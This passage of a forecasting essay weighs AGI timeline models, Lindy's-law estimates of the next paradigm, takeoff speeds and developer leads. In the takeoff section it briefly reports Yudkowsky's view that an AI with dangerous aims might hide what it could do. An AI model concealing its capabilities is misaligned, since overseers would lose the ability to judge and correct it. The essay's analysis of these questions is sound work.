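Forecasters of the incremental path usually extend a trend until it reaches a chosen level. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has one of the most detailed models of this kind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) uses it to forecast when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It would be well short of general AI, but it would speed up the remaining work.

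Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. If uplift is $u$ today, the milestone needs an uplift of $U$, and the extra speed $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

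The answer depends more on today's uplift than on the uplift required. Raising the required uplift to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. Lowering today's uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, would add almost two years. In April, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, though they probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

An earlier version of the model had a bigger problem because it relied on METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster or slower than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings then take 40 months at a constant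 pace, 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes 10% more. A few years of noisy data aren't enough to tell which case is right.

The forecast moved sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now all expect that some time in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

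Several of their simpler extrapolations also point to 2027 or 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the inputs come from the same few months at one company. METR's own estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

These forecasts have also shifted in both directions before. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, although he wasn't always forecasting the same milestone. By April 2026 he was moving his dates earlier, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for the Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts summarize the latest data well, but because they move by years within months, they give little reason to trust any particular year.

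### What could bend the trend?

No trend of this kind can continue forever. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for another generation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this but argues that people are bad at guessing when a trend will flatten. Energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model released exceeded the curve's prediction.

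Money is one possible limit. Training costs have been rising about fivefold a year, according to figures cited in *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026). At that rate, a leading company that now spends $10 billion a year on training would have to spend $250 billion in two years and $1.25 trillion in three, well above what the four largest technology companies together planned to invest in 2026. Costs can't keep growing this fast for much longer unless AI starts to bring in far more money.

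Raffel compares language models to airliners, which have hardly become faster since Boeing designed the 747 in the 1960s. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the Atlantic crossing time wasn't worth the cost. Many users may likewise decide that today's models are good enough. The comparison works for someone who asks a model for a recipe, but it works less well for general AI, because a system that can do nearly all of an employee's work is worth much more to a company than one that can do half of it.

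Chips and data could also run short. The AI Futures model includes the supply of computing power but has no separate term for data, and assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Lifland adds a little time to his own forecast to account for this, because developers may not be able to rely fully on artificial data for some skills.

Even if the trend continues, it may be a poor guide to when general AI will arrive, because time horizons vary with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI systems' time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies.

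If time horizons double every four months, horizons on ordinary company work are about six months behind those on METR's tests. Horizons on easily checked tasks are up to 60 times longer than on company work, so a forecast based only on those tasks could be about two years too early. Both estimates assume that all horizons grow at the same rate. If horizons on hard-to-check tasks grow more slowly, the error gets larger every year.

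### How long until the next big idea?

The high-variance path has no curve to extend, because a design that nobody has invented has no scores. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the wait anyway in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to people who think general AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule for guessing how much longer something will last when nothing is known except how long it has lasted so far. Suppose a visitor finds a sign saying that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago. The visitor has arrived at a random moment between two eruptions, so the share of the wait that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If $a$ is the time already passed, the wait will last more than another $t$ only if that share is below $a/(a+t)$. The chance of this is

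$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander's essay, so $a$ is 9. The chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or one half, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that an advance as large as the transformer will come within three years. Alexander notes that three years is about when many people who believe in language models expect general AI.

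The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. The average wait is infinite because very long waits remain fairly likely. Alexander's conclusion is still sound, since a 25% chance within three years is far too high to ignore. But someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should also think the wait will probably be longer than in the incremental forecasts.

The timeline depends heavily on which past advance the next one has to match. Alexander calculated the middle two rows of this table, and the first and last rows apply his formula to other advances on his list.

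| Last advance of the kind needed | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

LeCun would probably choose the second or third row, because he wants to replace language models but not neural networks. The formula provides no basis for this choice, which changes the median from two years to 59 years.

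The formula also assumes that big advances come at a constant, though unknown, rate. But far more people now work on AI than in 2017. If research effort grows by 20% a year and the chance of an advance depends on effort instead of time, the median wait falls from nine years to a little over three. But the next idea may be harder to find, and if it needs about five times as much effort as the last, the median wait returns to nine years. Alexander thinks these two effects usually roughly cancel out, and that the growing number of researchers and the help of AI will make the real wait shorter. However, most of the new researchers work on language models, so effort on alternatives may have grown much more slowly.

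Finally, the next big advance might not be enough to produce general AI. The transformer was a huge improvement, but it wasn't enough. If the next comparable advance has an even chance of being enough, the 25% chance within three years becomes 12.5%.

A new design would also take time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of those years scaling up, which they wouldn't have to repeat because the data centres now exist. If a new design still needed two years of work, it would have to appear within one year to meet the three-year deadline. The chance of that is 10%, or 5% if only half of such advances are enough to produce general AI.

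### Putting the two paths together

General AI needs only one of the paths to work. As an illustration, suppose the incremental path has a 40% chance of producing it within three years, and a leap has the 12.5% chance just calculated. The 40% is invented. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.4)(1-0.125) = 47.5\%$$

The two paths probably aren't independent. More chips, more money and better AI researchers would help both, while a war or a strict law could hold both back. They therefore tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

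Alexander argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving, but that if scaling stopped working, they would try the alternatives "they already have lying around" and resume progress after a few months. If he is right, a leap would be more likely when the incremental path fails. His account assumes that one of the alternatives works, but no neolab has yet published a design that clearly beats language models at general tasks, so a stall could last much longer than a few months.

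In this table the overall chance of a leap is always 12.5%, and only the link between the paths changes.

| Link between the paths | Chance of a leap if small steps succeed | Chance of a leap if they fail | Chance of general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leap happens only if small steps also succeed | 31% | 0% | 40% |
| They tend to succeed together | 20% | 7.5% | 44.5% |
| Independent | 12.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
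| A leap is likelier when small steps fail | 5% | 17.5% | 50.5% |
| A leap happens only if small steps fail | 0% | 21% | 52.5% |

The link between the paths can change the answer by at most 12.5 percentage points. Raising the invented 40% to 60% would change it more, from 47.5% to 65%. Over such a short period, the main uncertainty is therefore how far language models can go. Over 20 years, a leap becomes much more likely, and the link matters more.

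### How sudden would the last stretch be?

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The economy now takes about 25 years to double. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this expectation to his view that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, and adds that they would already be useful. Even so, Christiano put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

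Gradual by this test can still be very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines an economy in which AI can replace people and AI's output triples every year. If people's output stays at 100, the numbers look like this:

| Year | AI's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output doubles in the first four years, counting a little growth in what people produce, and then doubles again in one year. This passes Christiano's test, although most people might not have noticed much after two years. If AI's output quadrupled each year, total output would rise by only about half in the four years before it first doubled in a single year, so growth that is just as smooth would count as sudden.

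Tom Davidson also forecasts continuous but fast progress. In his model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would give even this much warning. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, as they have with self-driving cars, and an AI with dangerous aims might hide what it could do. He also thinks self-improvement may have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each split atom causes an average of 0.999 more to split, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds. Similarly, a tiny increase in research ability might allow an AI that would soon have run out of improvements to keep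 finding more.

Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Alexander mostly agreed, because research discoveries don't disappear the way a reaction can die out, so an AI that helps a little keeps helping. The record since then favours Christiano on this point. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was speeding up the company's progress well before it could do all the research by itself. But Yudkowsky had complained that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. One calculation by Lifland and colleagues assumes that the speed-up from AI rose from 1.2-fold in May 2026 to 1.7-fold in November, which would be closer to Yudkowsky's idea of "before" than to Christiano's.

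Byrnes expects something much more abrupt, and he doesn't need self-improvement to get it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving}}$$

People who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that improvement will keep getting harder but that AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to fall sharply once somebody finds the brain's learning algorithm, which he thinks is simple and needs little compute to run. He expects the new design to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and in the extreme case this could happen during a single training run of a few weeks. He thinks the developers probably wouldn't sell an early version, because their time would be better spent on improving it. But he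 doesn't expect this soon. In 2025 he guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years.

The usual objection to a sudden leap is that forecasters would see a rival design catching up first. When transformers replaced LSTMs, the best published loss began to fall less than twice as fast as before, whereas fitting eight years of ordinary progress into one would require an eightfold speedup. On this view, a promising alternative might appear in 2027, giving forecasters two years' notice before it overtook the transformer in 2029. Progress would then be one and a half to two times as fast, without a sudden jump.

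One earlier transition is weak evidence, and both designs in it learned by predicting text. People would also have to be paying attention, and Byrnes points out that a new design will struggle to attract attention until it does something language models can't. As language models improve, that standard rises, so a new design must improve more before most people notice it. A late leap is therefore more likely to look sudden than an early one, even if the design itself improves at the same pace.

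### How far ahead would the winner get?

A sudden advance matters more if only one developer has it. In "Friendliness Factors", which *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* lists among the preliminaries to the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that competitors' results are more unequal when they start with very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Results are closer when ideas leak and when competitors share standards that make the leaked ideas easy to use.

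By these factors, the incremental path should produce small leads, because its gains come from many choices and nearly everyone uses transformers. The best measurements come from comparing American and Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average gap of about seven months between public models, and its writer would add two more months because American companies hold their best models back for longer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August, but warned that the index may understate the gap.

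American advances leak to Chinese companies, which explains much of why the gap is so small. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They also gain by waiting, since training materials that are expensive for the leader are often much cheaper a few months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise argues that either country's advances soon reach the other, so computing power accounts for most of the gap.

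These channels may be narrowing. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways round them. A company that kept its best models for internal research would leak even less, because outsiders couldn't use those models to collect outputs to copy.

Large changes don't always give larger leads. DeepSeek needed only about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models with a published method. A big idea can often be explained briefly, which makes it easy to pass on, while hundreds of small improvements are harder to steal all at once. But a new laboratory that releases nothing gives its rivals no outputs to train on, and if its design is very different, most of their experience with transformers won't help them. A leap might give a very long lead or almost none, depending on how well its inventors keep the secret.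 If Byrnes is right about how little computing power is needed, rivals could use a leaked secret without a large data centre.

A lead of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. If AI researchers made the leader five times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to almost three years of improvement at today's pace.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is compared with the last stretch of progress to general AI. If AI progresses steadily from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them over three years, a follower seven months behind could do about 84% of jobs when the leader reached 100%. If one training run makes all that progress in a few weeks, the same follower would still have nothing that looked impressive.
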